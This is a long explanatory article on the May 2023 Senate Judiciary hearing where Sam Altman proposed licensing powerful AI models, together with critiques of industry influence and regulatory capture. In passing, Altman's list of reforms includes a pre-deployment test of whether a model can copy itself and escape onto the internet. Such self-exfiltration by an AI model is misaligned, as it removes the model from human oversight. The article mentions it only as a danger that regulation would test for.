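# The May 2023 Senate AI hearing with Sam Altman and the charge of regulatory capture

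## The hearing and what the three witnesses proposed

On 16 May 2023, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee spent almost three hours asking three witnesses how Congress should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, suggested that the government license the most powerful AI models. Christina Montgomery of IBM and the scientist Gary Marcus made their own proposals. Critics say Congress let the AI industry set the agenda in that year's hearings, and some add that licensing would let the largest companies shape their own regulator.

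Licensing here means requiring companies to have government permission, which the government can withdraw, to develop or release certain AI models. A capability threshold is the level of ability above which a model would be subject to licensing. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the regulated firms instead of the public.

### Why the Senate held the hearing

The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal introduces the session as the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI". Two later transcripts in the series, the committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* and *Oversight of A.I.: Legislating on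 Artificial Intelligence*, are dated 25 July and 12 September 2023.

OpenAI had launched ChatGPT only six months before Altman testified (Fortune, 2025). The first concerns came from teachers, who worried about cheating on homework. By May, concern had spread to falsehoods, copyright and jobs, according to *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023). Altman and other technology executives had visited the White House earlier that month, and he dined with dozens of lawmakers the night before the hearing. European legislators were already drafting AI rules, but Congress showed no immediate sign of doing the same.

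Blumenthal, the chairman, opened the hearing by playing a recording of what sounded like his own voice. Voice-cloning software had produced the audio, and ChatGPT had written the words. He asked what would have happened if the same tools had produced an endorsement of Ukraine's surrender. He argued for acting early mainly because Congress, in his view, had failed to "seize that moment" with social media and had left children exposed to predators and toxic content. He wanted AI companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access.

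Richard Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, found the hearing historic for another reason. He could not remember large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", and observed that many senators had built careers on keeping government out of the way. He asked what had changed. Montgomery answered that IBM's business depended on public trust in the technology, and that the company had been calling for this kind of regulation for years.

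### The proposals

Altman's central suggestion in his opening statement was that the government might combine licensing with testing requirements for both the development and the release of models "above a threshold of capabilities". He was clearer about where that threshold would lie only after Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia pointed out that any law would have to define what it covered, and asked him to try.

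Altman replied that the easiest test would be compute, the amount of computing power that goes into a model. A law could require a licence for every model above a set threshold, but the threshold would have to change, for instance by falling as researchers found more efficient algorithms. Altman preferred a test of what a model can do, which would be harder to write but more accurate. When Ossoff asked for examples, Altman named models that can manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs and models that could help create new biological agents. He suggested that less capable models could come under a different framework, so that the law would not hold back start-ups, individual researchers or the open-source community, whose members publish software for others to use and modify.

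Altman meant the licensing scheme for future systems. Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii said she could not picture a licensing scheme for such a vast technology, and that a rule on labelling AI-generated images would not need one. Altman agreed. He wanted licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence, AI with broad abilities on a par with those of humans, and not for "what these models are capable of today". In *Questions for the Record*, written answers dated 22 June, Altman (2023) added registration and disclosure to the proposal, again for future generations of the most capable models. He compared the idea to licences in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. A licensee might have to assess a model's risks before release and adopt up-to-date security measures. Altman left open how to define the models and how to avoid an undue burden on smaller firms.

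Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had also founded AI companies, distrusted the industry. He told the senators that the big companies' preferred plan "boils down to 'Trust us.'" As a first step, he proposed giving independent scientists access to AI systems before wide release, in something like a clinical trial. The developer would make a safety case, arguing with evidence that the product's benefits outweigh its harms, and qualified outsiders would review it. He cited Auto-GPT, an open-source program that gave a language model access to the internet and to source code, and argued that someone outside the project should have checked it for cybersecurity risks.

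Marcus cared more about the size of a release than about a fixed level of ability. He worried that a system could reach 100 million people without any external review. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, dated 13 June, Marcus (2023) proposed little more than simple registration for small research deployments. In the same replies, he also called for broader licensing than Altman did. Every deployed generative AI system (one that produces text, images or other content) would need a licence and a watermark so that investigators could trace harm back to its source.

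Marcus wanted a Cabinet-level organisation to run all this. He thought existing bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission could deal with parts of the problem, but the risks were so numerous and the field moved so fast that someone had to follow it full time. He also wanted an international agency, and a research centre for AI safety modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. When Durbin asked how an international body would get its authority, Marcus admitted that the question was "probably over my pay grade". Altman supported the international idea and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. He thought the United States could use its influence over the chip supply chain to set standards that other countries would have to adopt.

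Montgomery was chief privacy and trust officer at IBM, which sold AI to businesses, not consumers. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), she asked Congress for "precision regulation", IBM's term for regulating specific uses of AI instead of the technology itself. She compared AI to a wrench, which a worker can use to assemble a desk or build an aeroplane. The rules for each product depend on what it is for, not on the wrench.

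This meant stricter rules for riskier uses, with a clear official definition of high-risk uses. A chatbot that recommends restaurants would face lighter rules than a system that supports decisions on credit, housing or employment. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, and disclose how a model performed and what data went into it. For high-risk uses, they would also have to assess how the system does on tests for bias and how else it could affect the public. In her written testimony, Montgomery called it "a serious error" to regulate AI "in a vacuum", apart from its application. Her position conflicted with any scheme that, like Altman's, starts from the power of the model.

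None of the witnesses wanted Congress to stop AI research. Marcus had signed an open letter that spring asking for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, but he told Hawley that he favored a moratorium on deployment instead, until developers had good safety cases. Altman thought audits and safety standards mattered more than a pause of a set length. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical.

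### Senator Graham's questions on licensing

The difference between the two companies became apparent when Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, the senior Republican on the full committee, questioned the witnesses. He started with Section 230, the provision of a 1996 law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post. All three witnesses agreed they did not want to repeat that experience with AI, and Altman confirmed that OpenAI was not claiming protection under Section 230.

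Graham then named statutes, lawsuits and agencies as three ways to protect consumers from a product. His model for an agency was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which governs how companies build nuclear plants and licenses them, so nobody can simply decide to build a reactor. He asked Altman whether he agreed that AI tools should need a licence, and Altman replied, "Yes. We've been calling for this." Graham then asked whether the simplest and most effective approach would be an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress". Altman said he would be enthusiastic about that, and Marcus answered, "Absolutely."

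Montgomery wanted "some nuances" and began to say that government should build on what it already had, but Graham interrupted her. She conceded that no existing agency regulated the technology as such. When Graham asked whether there should be one, she replied, "I don't think so," and he summed up IBM's position as seeing no need for an agency. She answered "some of them, potentially, yes" to the separate question of whether a company should need a licence to produce one of these tools. She was starting to explain that the law first had to define the risks when Graham moved on. She agreed that the technology was transformative, which made her position harder for Graham to understand.

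Graham asked Altman why OpenAI was so willing to have an agency. Altman replied that the technology had large downsides as well as benefits. Graham recommended to the committee an agency that issues a licence "and can take it away", since the prospect of going out of business would give companies an incentive to behave. "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do," Altman said.

Altman accepted a new agency and a licence that the agency could revoke. Marcus accepted the agency and, in later answers, licensing. Montgomery opposed the agency but allowed that some tools might need a licence. Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing* (2023) also reported that OpenAI and IBM both invited federal oversight but disagreed on whether it needed a new federal agency.

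### Senator Kennedy's request for concrete reforms

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might regulate it badly anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology to kill everyone. He then asked for specifics: which two or three reforms would each witness enact as king or queen for a day?

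Montgomery went first, with Kennedy breaking in repeatedly to ask what her terms meant. Her answer came to this:

- disclosure of the data that companies use to train a model, and of how the model performs
- continuous governance of models by the organisations responsible for them
- a legal definition of the highest-risk uses, with the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, as an example of a law that would ban some uses outright
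- impact assessments, and protection for training data

Marcus had three items:

- a safety review before widespread deployment, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies to medicines
- a nimble agency that monitors systems before and after release and has the authority to recall them
- public funding for research on safe and trustworthy AI, including AI that can reason about its own conduct

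Altman's list was the most detailed account of licensing that anyone gave that day:

- a new agency that licenses any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", can withdraw the licence and enforces safety standards
- a set of standards built on tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model must pass before deployment; one such test would check whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet
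- audits by independent experts, separate from both the company and the agency, of whether the model meets those standards

Kennedy followed up by asking whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules, and Altman preferred to keep the job at OpenAI.

### How far IBM moved

Montgomery's opposition to an agency softened over the rest of the morning. She told Senator Chris Coons of Delaware that existing regulators had said they could act in their own fields, and that she did not want to delay action on present risks. Coons replied that those regulators lacked resources and many of the legal powers they needed, and she agreed. Cory Booker of New Jersey then compared AI with cars, which several specialised federal agencies regulate. He asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble body to monitor AI, and she answered, "Oh, absolutely. Yes." She also said yes when Booker asked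 whether Congress should work out the right agency, but she spoke of Congress having the skills and resources to regulate uses of the technology and to understand emerging risks.

Three weeks later, IBM's written position was closer to Montgomery's initial one. *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (Montgomery, 2023), dated 5 June, lists the measures IBM supported, which include neither a new agency nor a licence. Existing agencies with technical expertise would enforce the rules, and the government would have a way to find gaps that those agencies could not fill. A federal law would override state laws on similar matters. The list also rules out a private right of action, which would let individuals sue under the new rules. At the hearing, however, Montgomery had agreed with Blumenthal that a legal duty of care fitted that idea.

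OpenAI and IBM also differed over liability. Altman's written answers favoured a new framework that would divide responsibility among AI services, the companies that build on them, and users. Montgomery thought existing common law would, for the most part, settle such questions.

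## The podcast's case that industry set the agenda

Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, host *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, a podcast that critiques exaggerated claims about AI. In episode 22, *Congressional 'AI' Hearings Say More about Lawmakers* (Bender and Hanna, 2023), recorded on 18 December 2023, they reviewed the year's work in Congress with Justin Hendrix, editor of the non-profit outlet Tech Policy Press. Their complaint is about agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and remedies lawmakers consider at all.

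The episode is mostly about House hearings, including one Bender had taken part in that October, and a series of closed Senate meetings. Hendrix alludes once to Altman's testimony at the May hearing, but nobody mentions Marcus, Montgomery, licensing or regulatory capture.

### ChatGPT in the hearing room

The hosts began with a recording of Nancy Mace, a Republican House member, who opened a hearing with a statement on AI's promise and risks and then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. Hanna wondered whether the regulators of any other technology behaved like "walking advertisements" for it. Hendrix called Mace's reveal a party trick that lawmakers in several countries had performed.

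Bender then read from the background paper given to House members for her own hearing, which stated that ChatGPT's training enabled it to "understand and generate humanlike language". She objected that ChatGPT understands nothing. She also disliked the paper's enthusiasm about benefits to nearly every part of society, because members were getting the sales pitch as background information.

Senators also brought chatbot output to the May hearing. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place, and it directed voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had asked for a song in the style of the country singer Garth Brooks, and used the result to press Altman on how OpenAI would pay artists. Hirono said a generated speech in her own style was so good that it almost made her wonder why she needed staff. Hanna's description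 fits Mace and perhaps Hirono, but Klobuchar and Blackburn used the output as evidence against OpenAI.

### Who attended the AI Insight Forums

The AI Insight Forums were nine closed meetings on AI that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer hosted with three other senators in autumn 2023. Schumer thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough for the subject. Reporters could not attend, and no official transcripts exist, but the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* reproduces participants' written statements from that forum. To supplement this limited record, Tech Policy Press listed everyone who attended the forums and interviewed some of them afterwards.

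During the episode, Bender counted 55 people on that list under the label "tech industry", with venture capitalists, defence companies and consultants listed separately. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, counted 127 attendees at the first seven forums, 17 at the eighth and 21 at the ninth. Bender's 55 would be a third of those 165 places, which count two repeat speakers each time they attended. Labour organisations had 13 places at the first seven forums and one at each of the last two. Industry's full share was larger than a third, but how much larger depends on how one classifies investors, trade associations and defence companies.

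The mix also varied considerably between forums. Miller describes the ninth, on national security, as "perhaps the least balanced", with two civil-liberties groups and one union among mostly technology and defence companies. Schumer put his first questions to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who joined most of the industry representatives in asking for more government money. Matthew Biggs, the union president, objected to spending billions on something "we're not even sure about". At the eighth forum, participants discussed whether alarm about AI was really an attempt at regulatory capture, but attendees told Miller that the group quickly dismissed the idea.

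The guest list also drew complaints inside the Senate. Hawley told reporters that the first forum was the "biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" and regretted that it was not a public hearing, according to Fortune (2023). More than 70 artists who work with generative AI had already written to Schumer asking for a voice. Axios (2023) reported that Schumer responded to such criticism by saying the table was "balanced and diverse" and included labour, civil rights groups and academics. One participant in the second forum told VentureBeat that civil society and industry had engaged with each other in good faith.

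The document that came out of the forums is a better guide to industry's influence than a head count, because a guest may attend and have no effect. In May 2024 Schumer's group published the document as a "roadmap" for legislation, which the hosts criticised in episode 34. Bender and Hanna (2024), in *Senate Dot Roadmap Dot Final Dot No Really Dot Docx*, found that its most concrete item was $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence. Axios (2023) had reported that participants at the second forum told Schumer the government needed to spend "at a minimum $32 billion". The participants may not have originated the figure, since Hanna notes that the roadmap draws on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body.

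Most of the protections in the roadmap are much vaguer. It asks committees to "consider" legislation, gives elections two paragraphs, and says that "some have concerns" about discrimination by AI systems. Bender noticed that the forums had set out to include developers, deployers and users of AI, but not the people it is used on. Hanna thought the invitations to unions and civil-rights groups were token. The roadmap does back a strong federal privacy law, in what Hanna called "probably the best paragraph in the piece". The hosts' best evidence that the forums favoured business is that the industry came away with a sum of money, while its critics got a statement of support.

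### Innovation, p(doom) and Altman's return

Hendrix pointed out that Schumer had introduced the forums by calling innovation their "North Star". He thought this ruled out in advance any outcome that would hinder innovation, and made a more just and equitable democracy a perhaps welcome but secondary goal.

Schumer opened the eighth forum by giving each of the 17 participants up to thirty seconds to state their p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction, and a matching "p(hope)". Bender compared this to a "sophomore dorm room conversation". She wanted senators to spend the time on labour rights, privacy and what companies should have to prove before they automate something. It annoyed her that the objector Miller quoted, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, did not object to the subject itself. He objected only to forecasting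 doom, which he thought was something to decide about.

The p(doom) question, however, fits poorly with the claim that industry controlled the agenda. Russell told Miller that several people had put their p(doom) at zero, and that they were almost exactly the ones with a financial interest in the matter. The participant who welcomed the question ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the danger of AI escaping human control. The question may well have crowded out discussion of present harms, as Bender says, but many of the companies' own people seem to have thought the risk wasn't real.

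The podcast's argument ends with Altman himself. OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023 and then took him back, and on 29 November a reporter asked Schumer about it. Schumer said that he had talked to "Sam", that the country wanted to stay ahead in AI, and that there was relief in the industry "and probably in the country". To Bender, this sounded like a legislator protecting American corporations instead of the American people. Hendrix drily summarized Schumer's logic: if OpenAI succeeds, America succeeds. He thought Altman's large donations to Democrats might explain some of Schumer's warmth, and noted that hardly anyone outside the board yet knew why it had fired Altman. Schumer was answering a reporter's question, not proposing a law, but he was still vouching for the head of a company that Congress was deciding how to regulate.

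### What the hosts wanted instead

The episode's main alternative is a federal privacy law. Hendrix recalled that the American Data Privacy and Protection Act had bipartisan support but never got a vote in the Senate. As he understood it, Schumer and other Democrats had held it up there. He contrasted this basic unfinished work with lawmakers' interest in "exotic" problems and "exotic" new rules. Responding to companies that say regulation cannot keep up with AI, Hanna said that much of the problem is about data and that scholars have worked on data privacy for years.

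For a fuller programme the hosts turned to Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and a former adviser at the Federal Trade Commission. In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee, West had warned about concentration among AI firms, about companies using privileged data to charge higher prices, and about systems that shut people out of markets. She made three recommendations:

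- give existing agencies the resources to enforce the laws they already have
- set firm limits on uses of AI that have harmed consumers or competition, and pass a privacy law that restricts how much data companies may collect
- legislate against the gatekeeping power of the dominant digital platforms

West was making these proposals to Congress, as the hosts acknowledged. Bender said near the start that some members and staff were asking good questions, and at the end that there was "some good stuff going on in these hearings". Hanna and Hendrix also praised a Senate Homeland Security Committee hearing on the philosophy of AI, where the witnesses included the economist Daron Acemoglu and the philosopher Shannon Vallor, and where labour was a main subject. Bender was open about playing clips of hype because hype is the podcast's target. The episode therefore shows that Congress produced plenty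 of hype, but not what share of the year's hearings it made up.

### Dinners and private meetings

Hendrix got the date wrong in his one remark about Altman's testimony. He said that when Altman appeared before the Senate "earlier this fall", several senators had dined with him the night before and called him Sam. Altman testified in May 2023 and, according to Fortune, did not appear before Congress again until May 2025.

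Hendrix seems to have merged two dinners. The one on the eve of the hearing was for members of the House, as the office of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said beforehand in a report carried by The Express Tribune. The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023) puts the attendance at 60 and names Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, as the other host. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia hosted Altman and more than a dozen fellow senators at a steakhouse on the evening after Altman testified. Hendrix was partly right about the use of Altman's first name. Booker used it repeatedly, but no other senator addresses Altman that way in the transcript.

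At the House dinner, Altman had ChatGPT draft a bill naming a post office after Lieu, and then a speech for Johnson to introduce it. That same week, Bender told Fung (2023), in *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress*, that it was "very very bad" that the head of a company facing regulation could put on a "magic show" for the regulators just before a hearing on the subject. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* left open whether the dinner had helped Altman with the Senate. That is fair, since the senators who questioned him had not been the guests.

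Senators had met him privately in other settings, though. By June 2023 Altman had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress, The New York Times reported. At the hearing, Booker mentioned their earlier conversations, and Blumenthal told Altman he knew from their private talks how much Altman cared. Blumenthal also thanked OpenAI and IBM, on the record, for meeting senators privately and "helping to guide what we're going to do". This is stronger evidence that industry set the agenda than anything in the episode, because Blumenthal chaired a subcommittee that intended to write the rules for AI and was crediting two AI companies with guiding it. The public has no account of what the companies told him in private.

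West attributed the "chummy" hearing to intimate events such as Altman's private dinner, according to press coverage reproduced by the AI Now Institute. She said executives like Schmidt encouraged the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress to understand, which she called a "convenient narrative" that moves accountability from elected officials to the industry. Speaking to CNBC (2023), she said that telling Altman he should run a new agency was "not an accountability posture". Kennedy had only asked about Altman's qualifications for the job, though Altman did offer to send him the names of people who could do it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was more concerned that Congress had grounded its discussions in corporate interests from the start, when it could have asked the companies last.

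OpenAI presented Altman's meetings with lawmakers as a way to close a knowledge gap between Silicon Valley and Washington. House members had also attended what they called an "AI 101 course" from two academics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Antonio Torralba and Aleksander Madry, according to Semafor. In December, Madry attended Schumer's eighth forum as OpenAI's head of preparedness.

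Altman still has access to senior lawmakers. In June 2026, Semafor reported that he was about to meet Schumer, Johnson (by then Speaker of the House), and Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted the public to own half the equity of the leading AI companies. Altman is very unlikely to have chosen the topic of a meeting with Sanders.

### Who chose the topics in May

Senators spent most of the May hearing on subjects other than the powerful future systems for which Altman proposed licences. If the industry had controlled the subject matter, they would presumably have spent it on those systems. Hawley asked whether campaigns could use language models to predict and then steer voters' opinions. Klobuchar raised the survival of local newspapers, Blackburn raised copyright and privacy, and Alex Padilla of California asked about the quality of AI in languages other than English. Ossoff warned Altman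 about harm to children. Graham and Hawley asked whether injured people could sue, and Booker worried about a few companies controlling the technology.

Extinction came up early in the hearing but was barely discussed. Blumenthal read out Altman's old statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, which Blumenthal called his own "biggest nightmare". Altman answered the question about jobs. Marcus pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Altman then spoke of "significant harm to the world" without mentioning extinction. Near the end, he observed that most of the session had gone to current risks, which he considered appropriate, and asked senators to make time for more capable systems too. Bender found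 a preoccupation with doom in Schumer's forum in December, but the May hearing largely lacked it.

The companies also faced criticism at the hearing. Marcus, testifying under oath beside Altman, recalled that OpenAI had promised to benefit humanity without any need for financial return. Seven years later, he said, it was "largely beholden to Microsoft", its main investor, and "humanity has taken a back seat". Later in the session, he vouched for Altman's sincerity.

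The written record also includes critics of the industry. The Senate Judiciary Committee printed letters from the consumer group Public Knowledge, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and Ed Stackhouse, a member of the union at Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Center's report is more than 1,200 pages long. Stability AI, which makes image generators, and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, also sent letters.

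All this is strong evidence against the charge that industry chose the problems. It is much weaker evidence against the complaint about access, because senators could not question people whose letters were only printed in an appendix. Two of the three witnesses worked for AI companies, and none spoke for workers, artists or people denied loans by an algorithm. When senators moved from a problem to its remedy, they often asked Altman. Blackburn asked him how to compensate musicians. Ossoff asked him what an AI law should cover, and then what a national privacy law should contain. Altman said that privacy law was very far outside his expertise and that many specialists could answer better, but Ossoff still asked him to weigh in.

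Senators had remedies of their own. Hawley proposed a federal right to sue AI companies, which neither OpenAI nor IBM had requested, and Peter Welch of Vermont had already introduced a bill for a new digital regulator while in the House. But the companies had been able to make their case privately before the hearing, where they could then comment on everyone else's proposals.

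## Whether licensing would serve the companies it regulates

A company's private access to senators matters less if the policy it favours is also good for the public. Supporters of licensing think it would be, because some AI models could do damage that no later penalty would repair. Critics think licensing would mostly protect the companies big enough to get a licence.

### The case for permission before release

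Two months after the hearing, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out a detailed case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They focused on "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that might threaten public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they may miss a dangerous ability when they test it. They also struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and they cannot recall its files once strangers have copied them. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to its language model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on several websites.

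Unlike fines and lawsuits, a licence applies before any harm occurs. Under a deployment licence, a developer would have to show that a model met safety standards before releasing it widely, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that this would be enough for the most dangerous models, since thieves could take a model before its release and companies use their own models internally. They therefore also considered a licence to develop such models, which might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training. They found precedents in American rules for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens. They would reserve licences for the riskiest activities, where other regulation looked inadequate.

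Nuclear power was the favourite precedent at the hearing. Graham had raised it in his questions about an agency, and Welch returned to it near the end: "You don't build a nuclear reactor without getting a license." Altman called this a great analogy. The comparison supports licensing in principle, since few people would want to rely on lawsuits after a meltdown. It is less helpful for designing the rules, because a reactor is a large building with one main purpose and engineers know a lot about how it can fail, while an AI model is a file with more uses than anyone can list in advance. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, saw similar problems in copying the approval process for medicines. The product is hard to define, and regulators may not even be able to put probabilities on what could go wrong. They objected to a simplistic copy of that process, not to every form of approval.

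Support for licensing extended beyond the AI companies. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told the Senate that "we need a licensing regime", according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for an approval system. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52% of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, and a later survey that put support at 70%. Their own paper has closer ties to the industry, as its 24 authors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though a note says that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. They list regulatory capture and the concentration of power in licensed companies among the dangers of their proposal.

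In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley turned the idea into a short plan for legislation, the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, which Blumenthal's office published. An independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The plan combined Altman's focus on powerful models with Montgomery's focus on risky uses. Licensed developers would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, look after their data properly and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share its enforcement powers.

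### Compliance costs and small rivals

The economist George Stigler set out a classic version of the capture argument in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. Keeping out new competitors is one of the most valuable things a government can do for an established firm. A few firms with a lot to gain will organise to get this protection, while members of the public each lose only a little and have less reason to pay attention. Stigler noted that the federal airline regulator had not let in any new major airlines since Congress created it in 1938.

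Samuel Crombie, a former product manager at Microsoft AI, and Jack Nicastro applied this kind of reasoning to Altman in an article for the economics website Econlib, though they cited the economist Don Lavoie rather than Stigler. They described licences and mandatory tests as barriers to entry. In their view, OpenAI could protect its profits by having the government reduce the number of competitors instead of improving ChatGPT.

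Licensing could favour large companies even if no rule mentions size. Suppose a licence costs every applicant $10 million a year in tests, audits and lawyers. One company has revenue of $5 billion and another has $20 million, and each would otherwise keep a tenth of its revenue as profit. The licence would cost the large company 0.2% of its revenue and reduce its profit from $500 million to $490 million. It would cost the small company half its revenue and turn a $2 million profit into an $8 million loss.

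Altman proposed a capability threshold that would exempt small developers. When Welch asked about the perils of a new agency, Altman said that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". Marcus, who supported both an agency and licensing, then named regulatory capture as "the other obvious peril". He feared rules that would look like action but "just keep out the little players", because only big companies could bear the burden. He added that he fully agreed with Altman.

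The exemption would save the small company in the example, but only while its models stayed below the threshold. If a better model would add $6 million to its yearly profit but require the licence, the company would do better not to build it. The large company would then have one fewer serious competitor. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that the government subsidise compliance for smaller organisations, which would reduce this problem at public expense.

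Crombie and Nicastro probably exaggerate how much a licence would add to existing barriers. They put the price of an advanced AI chip at about $40,000 and say OpenAI needed tens of thousands of them. Even 10,000 would cost $400 million, so a licence at the hypothetical price would discourage few companies that could afford the chips. They say regulatory capture makes entry "virtually impossible" but do not estimate what a licence would cost. They also infer Altman's motive from OpenAI's incentives. Altman told Kennedy he had no equity in the company, although a rule can favour a company whatever its chief executive intends.

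Altman told Booker that only a small number of companies would be able to make the most advanced models. He saw benefits as well as dangers in this, because the government would have fewer companies to watch, but he also wanted enough of them to give consumers a choice. A regulator might reasonably prefer overseeing five laboratories to overseeing five hundred, but that preference would benefit the five and leave the regulator little reason to help new companies enter the market.

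The argument from cost also becomes stronger over time if the licensing threshold is a fixed level of ability. In June 2023 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out in Normal Tech's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that the cost of training an image-recognition system of a given quality had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open-source language models, would cost less than $1 million to train, using 384 chips for 60 days. As costs fall, smaller developers will reach the same ability and need the same licence. Lawmakers could raise the threshold to spare them, but that would exempt models they had previously considered dangerous enough to license.

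### Where the threshold falls

Established companies could also benefit if lawmakers regulated only products more powerful than the ones they already sell. In the podcast episode *The White House And Big Tech Dance The Self-Regulation Tango*, recorded on 11 August 2023, Bender and Hanna (2023) found this feature in voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed with the White House. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting them from theft and developing ways to mark AI-generated images and sound. Any commitment that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any already released. The document named GPT-4 and several competitors as the models that new ones would have to exceed.

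Hanna compared this to the open letter calling for a pause, since the companies were making money from their existing models and would restrict only stronger ones. Bender asked what "powerful" meant and how anyone would measure it. She noted that the companies promised nothing about the harms of models already in use. The promise to mark AI output also left out text, which is most of what chatbots produce.

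When a listener joked in the chat about "agency capture", Bender replied that there was no agency to capture. The hosts were discussing voluntary promises, so applying their point to licensing is an inference. The text of those promises gives the inference some support, because the companies intended to keep them until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" took effect. Bender paraphrased this as "please regulate us exactly like this".

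Some licensing proposals did follow this pattern. Altman's, for one, was meant only for future systems. Anderljung and colleagues thought that licences for present-day systems could impose an excessive burden. Some of them preferred to define frontier AI by whether developers were trying to go beyond existing abilities, for example by covering models trained with more computing power than any already in use. They had a reason besides commercial interest, since they did not think current models posed a large-scale threat to public safety. People who worried more about discrimination or false information had less reason to accept an exemption for current models.

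Blumenthal and Hawley's framework gives GPT-4 as an example of a model whose developer would need a licence, so a licensing law need not spare existing products. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* supported the plan but asked for specific thresholds, which the oversight body would adjust as it learned more. Adjustable thresholds would let the law keep up with the technology, but companies could lobby the body each time it reconsidered them. A numerical test leaves less room for lobbying. In September 2025 the two senators proposed a mandatory evaluation programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a fine of $1 million for each day a developer deployed a model without taking part, as Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported.

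The complaint that licensing would spare existing products does not fit easily with the complaint that it would hurt small rivals. A threshold just above the best existing models would not stop anyone from matching those models. It would first affect whoever built the next generation, which in 2023 meant OpenAI and its few close competitors. Those companies would avoid review of the products they already sold, which would disadvantage people harmed by those products rather than competing firms.

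### Who would run the regulator

Kennedy gave critics a memorable example when he asked whether Altman could administer the rules himself. Altman replied, "I love my current job," to laughter, and offered to recommend other people. Will Oremus, a technology writer at The Washington Post, discussed the exchange in *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, on the radio programme On the Media. He wondered whether it was still regulatory capture if senators "just hand you the keys".

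Kennedy could not appoint anyone to run an AI agency, and a list of names would not have put OpenAI in charge of one. But asking a company who should regulate it is a common way for a regulator to start depending on industry. Anderljung and colleagues explain that companies know more about the technology than the government does, so a regulator without its own experts has to rely on what the companies tell it. Advice from the industry may then tilt the rules in its favor, even if everyone involved is honest.

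Oremus also listed rules that Altman had not asked for: a ban on training models on artists' work without consent, disclosure of training data, and liability for bad advice. The transcript supports him on artists, since Blackburn asked Altman to promise to get their consent first, and he did not make that promise. Oremus overstated Altman's position on liability when he said Altman did not think AI companies should be liable if a model gave someone bad advice. Altman told Graham that companies needed clear responsibility, though he was vague about how much.

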